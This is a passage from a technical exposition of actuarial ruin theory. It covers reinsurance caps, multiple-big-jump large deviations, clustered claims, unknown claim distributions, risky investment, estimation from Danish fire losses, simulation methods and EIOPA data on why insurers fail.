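Asmussen and Pihlsgård also worked out how R behaves as the cap grows. Write the tail of the uncapped claims as ℓ(x)x^(−α), where ℓ changes more slowly than any power of x. Then, for large K,

R ≈ (1/K) · [(α−1) log K + log log K − log ℓ(K) + log((α−1)(c−λm)/λ)].

R therefore goes to zero as K grows, slightly more slowly than 1/K. The formula is accurate only when the cap is large. For the Pareto insurer, it gives 0.078 at K = 100, where the true value is 0.056, and 0.0128 at K = 1,000, where the true value is 0.0121.

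A rough count of claims explains the leading term. To exhaust a reserve much larger than K, the insurer needs about u/K claims close to the cap. Each of them contributes a factor of about K^(−(α−1)) to the probability, so the product is

K^(−(α−1)u/K) = exp(−u(α−1)(log K)/K).

Asmussen and Pihlsgård found the exponential and Embrechts–Veraverbeke formulas far apart at u = K, which they had considered as a natural place to switch between them. The gap exists even though the leading term makes exp(−RK) fall roughly like K^(−(α−1)), as P(L > K) does. Cramér's constant C also depends on the cap, and falls like 1/((α−1) log K) as K grows.

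Even a high cap can greatly reduce the reserve an insurer needs. Only one in 133,000 of the Pareto insurer's claims exceeds 100, and the part above 100 costs an average of 0.0004 per claim. If a reinsurer pays that part, a reserve of 248 is enough to keep the probability of ruin at or below 1 in a million, by Lundberg's inequality. Without the cap, the insurer needs about 4,500. Even if the reinsurer charges several times the expected cost, the insurer's margin of 0.2 per claim barely changes. The capped reserve assumes that the reinsurer always pays.

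The cap also changes the path to ruin. From a reserve far above the cap, the surplus declines steadily, as it does with other light-tailed claims. But under the reweighted law that describes this decline, claims at the cap are about 260 times as frequent, so one arrives roughly every 500 units of time. The surplus falls by about 240 over that period, and the capped claim accounts for 100 of it.

### A cap that grows with the reserve

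An insurer with more capital can afford to keep more of each claim. If it caps its share of each claim at 40% of its initial reserve, however large that reserve is, two claims can cost it at most 80% of the reserve, so ruin by large claims alone takes at least three.

Rhee, Blanchet and Zwart (2018), in *Sample Path Large Deviations for Lévy Processes and Random Walks*, proved that this simple count gives the right answer for regularly varying claims. If the cap is a fraction b of the reserve, the number of large claims is

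j = ⌈1/b⌉,

the smallest whole number that is at least 1/b. The probability of ruin within a time proportional to u then falls like u^(−(α−1)j), apart from slowly varying factors.

The exponent is multiplied by the number of large claims because the claims are independent. Over a time proportional to u, the insurer receives a number of claims proportional to u, and each has a probability of order u^(−α) of being comparable to the reserve. The chance of one such claim is therefore of order u^(−(α−1)), and the chance of j such claims is of order u^(−j(α−1)). The rest of the path stays close to typical, since any further unusual behaviour would make the path less likely.

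The table shows the effect of doubling the reserve, the cap and the time horizon together for claims with α = 3, like the Pareto insurer's.

| Cap, as a share of the reserve | Large claims needed | Exponent | Ruin probability divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 60% | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 40% | 3 | 6 | 64 |
| 30% | 4 | 8 | 256 |

The exponent changes in steps. It stays at 6 as the cap falls from 49% to 34% of the initial reserve, although the ruin probability still falls, and it rises to 8 once the cap is below a third. Rhee and colleagues exclude caps that divide the reserve exactly. With a cap of 50%, for instance, two claims at the cap would exactly use up the reserve, so ruin would depend on the small ordinary gains and losses that the count leaves out.

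The same count holds over an unlimited horizon, according to a theorem that Asmussen and Pihlsgård adapt from Jelenković's work on queues. There, the factor 1/θ is also raised to the power j. Doubling the loading θ therefore divides the ruin probability by eight in the limit when ruin takes three claims, compared with by two when one claim is enough.

This theorem also limits where Cramér's formula is accurate. At a reserve of K/2, a single claim can cause ruin, so the true probability falls roughly like K^(−(α−1)) as the cap grows. Cramér's formula contains exp(−RK/2), which falls only about half as fast on a logarithmic scale. Its relative error at this reserve therefore grows without limit, and has already begun to grow at K = 1,000, where the formula is off by a factor of three.

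At moderate sizes, however, counting claims can be badly misleading. With K = 100 and a reserve of 250, the three-claim formula gives the Pareto insurer a ruin probability of about 1 in 200 million. Taylor's lower bound, which holds at every reserve, is 1 in 5 million, so the true probability is at least forty times as high. Most of these ruins must involve more than three large claims, or large claims combined with a long run of smaller losses. In Asmussen and Pihlsgård's tests, the approximation based on counting claims improved as K and α increased but still did worse than Cramér's formula.

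### Weibull and lognormal claims

The number of claims is the same for Weibull tails, but their sizes differ. In *Sample-path large deviations for Lévy processes and random walks with Weibull increments*, Bazhba, Blanchet and colleagues (2018) studied tails of the form exp(−x^a), with shape parameter a between 0 and 1. With a cap of 40% of the reserve, the likeliest combination is two claims at the cap and a third that makes up the remaining 20%. For regularly varying claims, the three sizes stay random, and each can be anywhere between about 20% and 40% of the reserve.

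The unequal split follows from the shape of the tail. The probability of several claims with sizes x₁, x₂ and so on is roughly exp(−(x₁^a + x₂^a + …)), so the most likely combination has the smallest sum of powers. Because x^a is concave, shifting an amount from one claim to another that is at least as large reduces this sum. The most likely combination therefore has as many claims as possible at the cap.

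For a = 1/2, with claims measured in units of the reserve, the sum is 2√0.4 + √0.2, or about 1.71. Three equal claims would give √3, or about 1.73, and a single uncapped claim gives 1. So the cap multiplies the logarithm of the ruin probability by 1.71, compared with 3 for regularly varying claims. If the probability without a cap is 1 in a million, the cap lowers it to roughly 1 in 18 billion, while a factor of 3 would lower it to 1 in 10¹⁸.

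Even without a cap, one large claim does not fully explain a large total loss for some Weibull tails. Bazhba and colleagues note that when a is above 1/2, the probability of a total loss proportional to the number of claims n is no longer close to the probability that one of them is that large. The largest claim still provides almost all of the loss, but ordinary variation in the other claims, of order √n, slightly reduces the size it must have. With such a tail, even this reduction makes the claim far more likely.

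For lognormal claims, Su and Rhee (2024) proved in *Sample-Path Large Deviations for Lévy Processes and Random Walks with Lognormal Increments* that, to leading order, the logarithm of the ruin probability depends only on the number of large claims needed for ruin, not on their sizes. The logarithm of a lognormal tail is roughly proportional to −(log x)², and multiplying a large x by 0.2 or 0.4 changes this relatively little. With a cap of 40%, the logarithm of the ruin probability is therefore about three times its value without a cap, as it is for regularly varying claims. But this result is much less precise than the one Rhee and colleagues obtained for regularly varying claims, because it gives only the logarithm, while theirs also gives the constant.

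When claims are capped, ruin most likely comes from the fewest large claims that can cause it, for all three kinds of tail. Bazhba and colleagues call this "the principle of the minimal number of big jumps". Their other example, a queue with three servers, shows that Weibull tails do not always follow it. New work arrives fast enough to keep one and a half servers busy, so if two very long jobs block two servers, the third cannot keep up and the queue grows. With regularly varying job sizes, a very long queue is most likely to form this way, given enough time. With Weibull sizes and a = 1/2, it is most likely to form when three jobs block all the servers. The queue then grows three times as fast, so each job needs to be only a third as long, and three such jobs are more likely than two of the longer ones.

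## How light-tailed claims can produce slowly falling ruin probabilities

In the previous sections, heavy-tailed claims made the ruin probability ψ(u) fall slowly as the reserve grew and, at large enough reserves, led to ruin by a single claim. These two effects can occur separately. For example, with inverse Gaussian claims and a loading of 300%, ψ(u) falls exponentially, yet if an insurer with a large reserve fails, the cause is typically one very large claim.

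The opposite case, where claims are light-tailed but ψ(u) falls slowly, matters more in practice. Even with exponential claims, ψ(u) can fall only like a power of u, or not tend to zero at all. This can happen if claims arrive in clusters, if the insurer doesn't know the claim distribution, if it invests its reserve in a risky asset, or if it lowers its premium towards break-even as its reserve grows.

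### Claims that arrive in clusters

Klinge and Schmeck (2026), in *Asymptotics of Ruin Probabilities in a Subordinated Cramér-Lundberg Model*, change only the timing of claims, by running the classical claims process on a random clock. Claims arrive one at a time while the clock moves steadily, but when it jumps ahead, all the claims from the skipped period arrive at once, as when one hailstorm damages many cars. The clock keeps pace with calendar time on average, so expected claims per unit of time and the net profit condition stay the same.

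Clustering lowers the adjustment coefficient R whenever R exists both with and without clustering. In the equation for R, claims enter through v = λ(E[exp(rX)] − 1), the rate at which the average of exp(rS(t)) grows. With a random clock, one unit of calendar time contains a random amount Λ of clock time, with mean 1, and the average grows by a factor of E[exp(vΛ)]. By Jensen's inequality, this factor is at least exp(v), the factor without clustering. The curve g is therefore higher at every positive r and returns to zero at a smaller r.

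The loss can be large. Suppose that the running insurer with exponential claims receives them only in catastrophes, which occur once every 10 units of time on average. Each brings all the claims from a skipped period, whose length is exponential with mean 10. A catastrophe that brings any claims then brings 11 on average, and their total cost is exponential with mean 11. The insurer is in the same position as before, but with amounts of money 11 times as large, so

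ψ(u) = (1/1.2) exp(−u/66).

For a ruin probability of 1 in 1,000 it needs a reserve of about 444, compared with 40 without clustering.

Ruin still comes through a long run of bad experience, but the individual claims are close to their usual size, so an actuary who looked only at claim sizes would see almost nothing wrong. Under the reweighted law, catastrophes that produce claims are 20% more frequent and bring 13 claims on average instead of 11, while the average claim rises only from 1 to 1.015.

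Claims from a real catastrophe arrive over time, because some damage is slow to appear or to be reported. Albrecher and Asmussen (2005), in *Ruin Probabilities and Aggregrate Claims Distributions for Shot Noise Cox Processes*, model this by letting each catastrophe raise the claim rate for a while. They found that the exponent is the same as if every claim arrived at the moment of the catastrophe. Spreading the claims out can lower the ruin probability, but for large reserves only by a bounded factor.

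Claims can also trigger one another. In a Hawkes process, each claim raises the claim rate by η, and the excess then decays at rate a, so each claim directly triggers η/a further claims on average. Aubert, Chevalier and Ly Vath (2026), in *Optimal dividend and capital injection under self-exciting claims*, note that the average claim rate is finite if η/a < 1, and that ψ(u) then decays exponentially if the premium exceeds average claims. The average claim rate is b/(1 − η/a), where b is the baseline rate. If η/a = 1/2, for instance, the insurer has to charge for claims at twice the baseline rate. If η/a ≥ 1, ruin is certain.

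Clustering alone therefore only slows the exponential decay. It has even less effect on an insurer with subexponential claims. If the clock is light-tailed, Klinge and Schmeck's results imply that the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula is the same with and without clustering, because one huge claim is still the most likely cause of ruin from a large reserve. Albrecher and Asmussen proved the corresponding result for delayed claims.

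### A catastrophe made of ordinary claims

The ruin probability ψ(u) falls slowly when the clock's jumps are heavy-tailed. Klinge and Schmeck show that if the probability that the clock advances by more than x in one unit of time falls like x^(−α), with α > 1, and the claims have a lighter tail, then ψ(u) falls like u^(−(α−1)). Independent claims with tail index α give the same power.

In their example, claims are exponential with mean 1 and arrive at rate 1, as for the running insurer. The clock advances steadily at nine tenths of normal speed. It also jumps once per unit of time on average, by a Pareto amount with mean 0.1 and tail index 1 + ε. With the running premium of 1.2, their formula becomes

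ψ(u) ~ (5/ε) · (0.1ε/(1+ε))^(1+ε) · u^(−ε).

In this example, nine tenths of all claims still arrive singly, and most of the clock's jumps are too short to contain a claim. But for ε = 1/2, the ruin probability is approximately 0.061/√u. Reducing it to 1 in 1,000 takes a reserve of about 3,700, and each further tenfold reduction multiplies the reserve by 100. Since ε can be any positive number, the decay can be arbitrarily slow.

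The problem is hard to see at small reserves. At u = 10 the power-law formula gives 0.019, while the insurer without clusters has a ruin probability of 0.157 from the slow accumulation of losses. The power law exceeds the ruin probability without clusters only when the reserve is above about 25.

Ruin from a large reserve typically happens much as it does with Pareto claims, with business normal until one event exhausts the surplus. Here that event is a cluster of claims rather than a single claim, so the single big jump principle applies to clusters. A cluster that costs 3,700 contains roughly 3,700 exponential claims, and the largest is usually only about 9. A cap of 100 on each claim would therefore almost never reduce what the insurer pays, but a cap on its total loss from one catastrophe would restore exponential decay of the ruin probability.

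### An unknown claim distribution

An insurer that sets its premium without knowing the claim distribution may be charging too little, and no reserve can make up for that. Albrecher, Constantinescu and Loisel (2011), in *Explicit ruin formulas for models with dependence among risks*, give a simple model of this. Claims are exponential with mean 1/Θ, where Θ is itself random and is drawn once, before the first claim.

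For a known Θ the ruin probability is

(λ/(cΘ)) · exp(−(Θ − λ/c)u) if Θ > λ/c, and 1 otherwise.

If Θ is at most λ/c, average claims are at least as large as the premium, so ruin is certain. To find ψ(u), average over Θ. Let f be its density, and for the profitable cases write Θ = λ/c + s. Then

ψ(u) = P(Θ ≤ λ/c) + ∫₀^∞ f(λ/c + s) · (λ/c)/(λ/c + s) · exp(−su) ds.

When u is large, exp(−su) is negligible unless s is very small, of order 1/u. Over such a short range the density is close to f(λ/c) and the fraction is close to 1, so the integral is approximately f(λ/c)/u. This gives

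ψ(u) ≈ A + B/u, where A = P(Θ ≤ λ/c) and B = f(λ/c).

*On an asymptotic rule A+B/u for ultimate ruin probabilities under dependence* (Dutang, Lefèvre and Loisel, 2013) shows that this rule holds for a wide class of models in both discrete and continuous time.

Suppose Θ is uniform between 0.8 and 1.2 for the insurer in our running example. The average claim is then 1.014, close to what the insurer assumed, and the tail of a claim is never heavier than exp(−0.8x). The insurer breaks even at Θ = 1/1.2, or 0.833, so A is 0.083 and B is 2.5.

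| Reserve u | ψ(u), Θ known to be 1 | ψ(u), Θ uniform | 0.083 + 2.5/u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.157 | 0.305 | 0.333 |
| 30 | 0.0056 | 0.164 | 0.167 |
| 60 | 0.000038 | 0.124 | 0.125 |
| 300 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.092 | 0.092 |

No reserve brings the ruin probability below 8.3%. At a reserve of 60, two thirds of ruined insurers charge a premium that doesn't cover their expected claims. Most of the other ruined insurers charge only slightly more than break-even.

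Ruin is very slow. Even in the worst case, Θ = 0.8, the insurer loses only 0.05 per unit of time, so a reserve of 60 lasts about 1,200 units on average. Ruin doesn't require any claim that is unusual under the true distribution. The problem is also hard to notice in time, because after 1,200 claims with mean 1.25, the standard error of the estimated mean is 0.036, and the insurer can't easily distinguish a true mean of 1.25 from the break-even value of 1.2.

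Whether the range of Θ includes the break-even value matters more than how wide the range is. If the insurer charged a premium of 1.25, it would break even at exactly Θ = 0.8. The floor of 8.3% would disappear and ψ(u) would be approximately 2.5/u, so a ruin probability of 1 in 1,000 would require a reserve of 2,500. With a premium of 1.30, the insurer is profitable at every possible Θ. Albrecher and colleagues point out that ψ(u) is then no larger than for an insurer with the worst possible Θ, and so it falls exponentially. A reserve of 223 would be enough, so raising the premium by 4% reduces the required reserve by more than 90%.

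An uncertain claim rate has the same effect, and ψ(u) tends to the probability that the rate is too high for the premium. Sakuma and Tashiro (2026) studied a model in which insurers can survive a negative surplus under a prescribed rule. They found that when every possible claim rate is profitable and F_I is subexponential, the ruin probability in this model is asymptotically the same as the classical one.

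### The same claim distribution with and without independence

Albrecher and colleagues also let Θ follow a gamma distribution, which turns out to connect the two versions of the running insurer. If the gamma distribution has shape 3 and rate 2, then averaging exp(−Θx) over Θ gives

P(X > x) = (1 + x/2)^(−3).

This is the Pareto distribution of the running example. But each insurer's claims are exponential with an unknown mean. A sample of claims looks Pareto only if it contains a single claim from each of many insurers.

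At a reserve of 60, the ruin probability ψ(u) is 1.5% with independent Pareto claims and about 24% with a common unknown Θ. As the reserve u grows, ψ(u) tends to zero with independent claims, but with a common Θ it tends to P(Θ ≤ 0.833), which is 23.4%. The distribution of a single claim therefore doesn't determine whether a large reserve makes the insurer safe.

The construction applies widely. Albrecher and colleagues cite a version of de Finetti's theorem which says that, in great generality, claims whose order carries no information behave like independent claims with an unknown common parameter. With any such sequence, an insurer's ruin probability could therefore stay above some positive level, however large its initial capital, if some possible values of the parameter make its premium too low.

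### Premiums that follow past claims

Dutang and colleagues suggest that ruin in these models can also mean that an insurer with little scope to raise its premium gives up a line of business after realising it's unprofitable. An insurer that can raise its premium is much better off.

A simple rule is to charge (1+θ)S(t)/t, the average cost of claims so far plus the usual loading. Albrecher and Asmussen work out what this does to a claim of size X at time T. The claim adds (1+θ)X/s to the premium rate at every later time s, which amounts to (1+θ)X·ln(t/T) by time t. The net loss at time t is therefore the sum over all claims of

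X · (1 − (1+θ) ln(t/T)).

With a 20% loading, higher premiums recover the amount of a claim at time T by time 2.3T. They recover a claim at time 10 by time 23, but take until time 2,300 to recover one at time 1,000.

For light-tailed claims with Poisson arrivals, the exponent under this rule is the positive solution r of

E[exp(rX) / (1 + (1+θ)rX)] = 1.

With exponential claims, the insurer in the running example gets an exponent of about 0.191 when its premium follows past claims, compared with 0.167 under a fixed premium. So following past claims helps only a little if the insurer already knows the claim distribution.

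When Θ is unknown, the gain is much larger. The rule doesn't use Θ, and doubling every claim doubles the premium. An insurer with parameter Θ and reserve u therefore has the same ruin probability as one with parameter 1 and reserve Θu. If Θ is at least 0.8, ψ(u) is at most the ruin probability of an insurer with Θ = 1 and a reserve of 0.8u. So ψ(u) falls exponentially, at a rate of at least 0.153, and no longer has a floor of 8.3%.

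Learning doesn't always restore exponential decay. In the gamma example, Θ can be arbitrarily close to zero, so average claims can be arbitrarily large. The reserve might then cover only a few claims, and the insurer could fail before it learned anything useful. By the same scaling argument, ψ(u) falls like u^(−3), which is still a power law, but it no longer stays above 23.4%.

The rule also creates a new way to fail. If the insurer has few claims early on, its premium falls, and it then charges too little when claims become more frequent. Under the reweighted law for this model, claims are rarer than usual during the first 43% of the time to ruin and more frequent afterwards. At the end, the running insurer receives claims about 24% more often than usual.

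Asmussen (1999), in *On the ruin problem for some adapted premium rules*, found that with heavy-tailed claims, the ruin probability under the rule is typically at least as large as with a fixed premium. The single claim that causes ruin raises the average, but too late for the insurer to collect the higher premium.

Other studies use Bayesian rules, which start from a prior belief about the unknown parameter. *On the risk of credibility premium rules* (Asmussen, Constantinescu and Thøgersen, 2021) compares updated with fixed premiums when the claim distribution is unknown. Li, Ni and Constantinescu make the same comparison for an unknown claim rate, and find that the result differs between what they call "historical" and "unforeseeable" risks. *Experience rating in the Cramér-Lundberg model* (Averhoff and Thøgersen, 2025) also considers unknown parameters.

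### Reserves in a risky asset

So far the reserve has earned nothing. Suppose that the insurer keeps all of it in an asset whose price follows a geometric Brownian motion with expected return a and volatility σ. Frolova, Kabanov and Pergamenshchikov showed for exponential claims that ψ(u) then falls like

u^(−β), with β = 2a/σ² − 1,

if β is positive, and that ruin is certain if it is negative.

The ruin probability falls as a power of the initial reserve u because investment gains and losses are proportional to the reserve. When the reserve is large, premiums and claims are small compared with the daily gains and losses on the asset, so the logarithm of the reserve is approximately a Brownian motion with drift a − σ²/2. The insurer gets into danger only if bad returns shrink the reserve from u to a size comparable with ordinary claims, which means the logarithm has to fall by about ln u.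 The probability that the Brownian motion ever falls by an amount y is exp(−βy), which equals u^(−β) when y = ln u.

For an expected return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, β is 3. At a volatility of 30% it falls to 0.78, and at 40% it is zero and ruin is certain too. The asset still has a positive expected return at 40%, but its typical long-run growth rate, a − σ²/2, is zero.

On the path to ruin, the asset has a long run of bad returns. With a volatility of 20%, the reserve shrinks by about 6% a year, so it takes about 115 years to fall from 1,000 to 1. Each tenfold increase in the initial reserve adds only about 38 years to the decline. Ordinary claims then exhaust what is left, so ruin requires neither a huge claim nor a market crash.

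*On ruin probabilities in the presence of risky investments and random switching* (2023) mentions similar results for other models, including power laws in discrete time with random interest rates and power-function bounds for assets whose prices can jump. *Exact asymptotics of the ruin probability in the Sparre Andersen model* (2026) allows more general distributions of the time between claims. It also compares the power law with an exact solution for the classical model when the insurer invests 90% of its reserve and β is about 1.16. In that case, doubling the reserve reduces the ruin probability by slightly more than half.

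The insurer can raise β by investing a smaller share of its reserve. If it keeps half in cash at no interest, the expected return halves but the variance falls to a quarter. With an 8% return and a volatility of 40%, ruin is certain if the insurer invests the whole reserve, but the ruin probability falls like 1/u if it invests half.

The slow decay comes from investment losses that grow in proportion to the reserve, so it does not arise when the insurer invests a fixed amount D instead of a fixed share. Whatever the size of the reserve, this investment adds −aDr + σ²D²r²/2 to g(r). At r = R the added term is negative if D is less than 2a/(σ²R), and the adjustment coefficient then rises. With a return of 8%, a volatility of 20% and one claim a year on average, the insurer in the running example with exponential claims could invest any fixed amount below 24 and be safer at large reserves than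 with no investment.

### A premium that sinks towards break-even

An insurer might lower its premium as it gets richer to attract customers, or divert part of its income to other activities. Denisov, Gotthardt and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic approach to risk processes with level-dependent premium rate*, study insurers whose premium rate approaches the break-even rate λm as their surplus grows.

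They prove that ψ(u) then falls more slowly than any exponential, even if claims have an upper limit. How slowly depends on how fast the margin disappears. If the premium rate at a large surplus y is λm + b/y, then ψ(u) stays within constant factors of u^(−p), where

p = 2bE[W] / (Var(X) + (λm)²Var(W)) − 1

and W is the waiting time between claims. This requires p > 0 and some moment conditions on the claims. For exponential claims with λ = m = 1, p is b − 1, and if b is 1 or less, ruin is certain.

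When b = 3, the loading is 20% at a surplus of 15, 5% at 60 and 1% at 300, and ψ(u) falls like u^(−2). This is the same power as for the Pareto insurer, even though claims here are exponential and the insurer always charges more than it expects to pay.

If the margin shrinks more slowly, the ruin probability ψ(u) falls faster. With a premium rate of 1 + b/√y, the logarithm of ψ(u) is approximately −2b√u, so ψ(u) falls like a Weibull tail.

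Such an insurer's surplus grows very slowly. With b = 3, it is typically around 280 after 10,000 claims, compared with about 2,000 at a constant loading of 20%. A large surplus gives less protection than usual because the insurer has almost no profit margin to help it recover from a series of losses.

Ruin comes from many ordinary claims, and the surplus fluctuates more than it steadily declines along the way. Under a diffusion approximation, the median time to ruin for b = 3 is about 0.36u². For a reserve of 60, this is about 1,300 units of time, compared with an average of about 250 for the exponential insurer with a constant loading. The time grows with the square of the reserve, rather than in proportion to it as with a constant premium.

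A minimum loading prevents the slow decay. Denisov and colleagues expect that if the premium rate settles above break-even, ψ(u) will behave much as it does in the classical model. If the insurer never let its loading fall below 5%, the exponent at large reserves would be 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048.

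## Estimating ruin risk from claims data, simulation and insurer failures

The formulas so far assume that the claim distribution, or at least its family, is known. A real insurer has only a list of past claims, and must judge from it whether its ruin probability falls exponentially or as a power law as its reserve grows. The answer depends mostly on the largest claims, and the list contains very few of them.

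### A tail all the way to infinity

No finite set of claims can confirm or refute subexponentiality, because it depends only on the far tail. Any sample is consistent with a cap above the largest claim so far, which would make the claims light-tailed. Glynn describes a common complaint that heavy-tailed models require claims to be subexponential "all the way to infinity" and that the actuary supplies most of that tail by choosing a parametric family.

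He replies with a theorem that he and Olvera-Cravioto proved in 2007. Suppose claims have a regularly varying tail, and the actuary knows the mean claim and P(X > x) for every x up to some level y. The actuary then computes the ruin probability from any regularly varying distribution that matches both. The ratio of the computed probability to the true one tends to 1 as the reserve u grows, provided y grows faster than u.

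If claims arrive as a Poisson process, the actuary needs to know the tail only up to u itself. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula for ψ(u) uses the distribution of the record falls L only up to u, and

P(L > x) = 1 − (1/m) ∫₀ˣ P(X > y) dy.

Claims above x enter this expression only through the mean m. Two insurers with the same premium, claim rate, mean claim and tail up to u therefore have exactly the same ψ(u), even if one has a cap on its claims above u and the other has none. Their ruin probabilities differ only at reserves larger than u.

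The objection can be answered in principle, but only with a lot of data. The Pareto insurer in the running example needs a reserve of about 165 for a ruin probability of 1 in 1,000, and only one in 582,000 of its claims is larger than that. If y has to be ten times the reserve, only one claim in 564 million is larger than y.

Estimating the mean accurately enough is no easier. The part of each claim above 165 costs the insurer 0.00014 on average, out of a mean claim of 1, so even a tiny error in the mean would exceed it. To estimate this cost directly from past claims with a standard error of 10%, the insurer would need more than 200 million claims, so in practice it has to extrapolate.

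### Danish fire losses

A standard dataset for this problem contains 2,156 Danish fire losses from 1980 to 1990, each over 1 million kroner. *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory* (McNeil, 1997) adjusted the losses for inflation and fitted curves to the largest ones. The biggest loss was 263 million kroner.

McNeil relies on a theorem of Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a wide class of distributions, the amount by which a loss exceeds a high threshold has approximately a generalised Pareto distribution, with tail

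(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

If the shape parameter ξ is positive, the losses are regularly varying with tail index α = 1/ξ. As ξ goes to zero, the tail becomes exponential.

The theorem doesn't give a minimum threshold. If the threshold is too low, the approximation is poor and the estimate is biased, but a high threshold leaves few losses to fit. The table gives McNeil's estimates for several thresholds, in millions of kroner, with standard errors in brackets. For the last two rows, he removed the largest loss or added one of 350 million. The last column uses the ruin formula for regularly varying claims, under which the reserve must be multiplied by 10^(1/(α−1)) for each tenfold reduction in the ruin probability.

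| Threshold | Losses above it | ξ | α | Size of a 1-in-10,000 loss | Reserve multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 (0.09) | 1.4 | 770 | 370 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 (0.14) | 2.0 | 306 | 10 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 (0.28) | 1.5 | 477 | 130 |
| 10, largest loss removed | 108 | 0.39 (0.13) | 2.6 | 201 | 4 |
| 10, one loss added | 110 | 0.60 (0.15) | 1.7 | 469 | 32 |

One loss out of 2,156 changes the multiplier from 10 to 4. At a threshold of 10, a 95% confidence interval for α runs from about 1.3 to 4.4, which accounts for sampling error but not for a badly chosen threshold. *Discussion of the Danish Data on Large Fire Insurance Losses* notes that the result of the Hill estimator, another common method, also depends on how many of the largest losses are included.

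McNeil considers it safe to conclude from the data that the tail is heavier than exponential, at least over the range of observed losses. But it is hard to tell one heavy-tailed family from another using the same data. A lognormal distribution fitted to all the losses is slightly too thin in the tail, and an ordinary Pareto distribution seems too heavy. The estimated 1-in-10,000 loss is 239 million under the lognormal and 1,453 million under the Pareto.

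An estimate of ξ near zero doesn't prove that claims are light-tailed. Lognormal claims are subexponential, yet their limiting value of ξ is zero, the same as for exponential claims.

McNeil recommends checking the largest losses carefully and never discarding them as outliers. He also sees a role for stress scenarios, in which the actuary adds hypothetical losses to the data.

### Why plain simulation fails

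Once an actuary has chosen a claim distribution, they can estimate the ruin probability by simulation, but plain simulation has two problems. A path that survives never ends, so there is no natural point at which to stop simulating it. Ruin from a large reserve is also so rare that most runs don't produce it.

The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula lets a computer estimate the probability of ruin without simulating endless paths of the surplus. The computer draws the number N of record lows, then the sizes of the N falls, and checks whether they add up to more than u.

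Rarity is harder to deal with. Each run returns 1 with probability ψ(u) and 0 otherwise, so after n runs the standard error, as a fraction of ψ(u), is about

1/√(nψ(u)).

For a ruin probability of 1 in a million, an estimate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million runs.

For light-tailed claims, Siegmund proposed a way to estimate ψ(u) by simulation in 1976. It simulates the insurer under the reweighted law that describes paths to ruin, so every run ends in ruin. A run that ends with deficit D is assigned the value exp(−R(u + D)), which converts its reweighted probability back to the original one. The average of these values estimates ψ(u).

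The method works well because the returned values vary little. The reserve multiplies all of them by the same factor, exp(−Ru), and only the deficit differs from run to run. For the insurer in the running example, with exponential claims, the standard deviation of the value from a single run is 17% of ψ(u), whatever the reserve. At a reserve of 60, plain simulation would need about 925 million runs to match the accuracy of 1,000 reweighted ones.

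With heavy-tailed claims there is no R, so this method can't be used. Capping the claims at a very high level would create one, but the simulated paths would then mostly decline steadily, while many of the real ruins would come from a single claim.

### Leaving out the largest fall

Asmussen and Binswanger (1997), in *Simulation of Ruin Probabilities for Subexponential Claims*, found a method that uses the single big jump instead. The computer draws the falls as before, but then discards the largest of them. Let S be the sum of the others and M the largest of the others. The discarded fall must be at least M, and it causes ruin if it exceeds u − S. So the run returns the exact conditional probability

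P(L > max(u − S, M)) / P(L > M).

Suppose the Pareto insurer has a reserve of 60 and the computer draws falls of 0.5, 3 and 1. Plain simulation returns 0, because the falls total only 4.5. The conditional method discards the 3, which leaves S = 1.5 and M = 1, and returns P(L > 58.5)/P(L > 1), or about 0.0025. Every run with at least one fall therefore adds a positive amount to the estimate.

Asmussen and Binswanger also tried discarding the last fall drawn, which is simpler. But if the huge fall comes earlier in the sequence, the run returns 1, as in plain simulation. Such runs are about as rare as ruin, so for large reserves this version is not fundamentally better than plain simulation.

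In one test, claims had a Pareto distribution with tail index 2 and mean 2, and the loading θ was 0.1. With a reserve of 1,000, six of 1,000 plain simulation runs ended in ruin, which gave an estimated ruin probability of (6.0 ± 4.8)·10⁻³ (95% confidence interval). Discarding the largest fall gave (5.3 ± 0.6)·10⁻³, and plain simulation would need about 64 times as many runs for an interval that narrow. Panjer's recursion, a numerical benchmark, gave 5.4·10⁻³. At a reserve of 50, where the ruin probability is about 0.19, the two simulation methods were equally precise.

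Another of their tests shows that a narrow interval can be misleading. Claims were a mixture of exponentials with a Pareto-like tail, the loading was 25% and the reserve was 100. Discarding the last fall gave an estimate of (8.2 ± 0.3)·10⁻⁵, but the exact value is 4.7·10⁻⁴, almost six times as high. Most of the ruin probability comes from rare runs in which an earlier fall is huge. If none occurs in the 1,000 runs, the estimate is too low, and the interval is narrow because the results vary little. Discarding the largest fall instead gave (4.1 ± 0.7)·10⁻⁴.

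Asmussen and Binswanger proved that for regularly varying claims, the standard deviation of their estimator falls essentially as fast as ψ(u) on a logarithmic scale, whereas under plain simulation it falls only half as fast. They knew of no earlier method that had achieved this for any rare event with heavy tails. The result also holds for lognormal claims but not for Weibull claims, although the method worked well for Weibull claims in their experiments.

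Later methods simulate the surplus claim by claim. Blanchet and Glynn published one in 2008. Ideally, the simulation would weight each possible next step by the probability of ruin after it. That probability is what the simulation is meant to find, so they use the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula instead and correct for the difference.

None of these methods reduces the uncertainty about the claims. An interval of ± 0.6·10⁻³ measures only the simulation error for one assumed tail. For data like the Danish losses, the choice between α = 1.4 and α = 2 matters far more than that error.

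### Why insurers fail

Records of actual failures suggest that few insurers are ruined in the way the classical model describes, by bad luck with adequate premiums. The European insurance supervisor EIOPA collected 180 cases of failure or near failure between 1999 and 2016 and asked national authorities for the main cause of each. EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2018) gives these shares for non-life insurers, whose business is closest to the model:

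| Main cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Too little money set aside for existing claims | 20% |
| Poor governance and control | 15% |
| Incompetent management or staff | 13% |
| Underwriting, including inadequate premiums | 9% |
| Investment and market losses | 8% |
| Claims that deviated from expectations | 2% |

Most of the other cases involved problems such as accounting, business strategy or conflicts with shareholders, and the breakdown gives no share for catastrophes. The sample isn't random, because each authority initially reported the five cases it considered most economically significant, according to EIOPA's *Failures and near misses in insurance* (2021). Choosing a main cause also involves judgement, since most failures have several causes.

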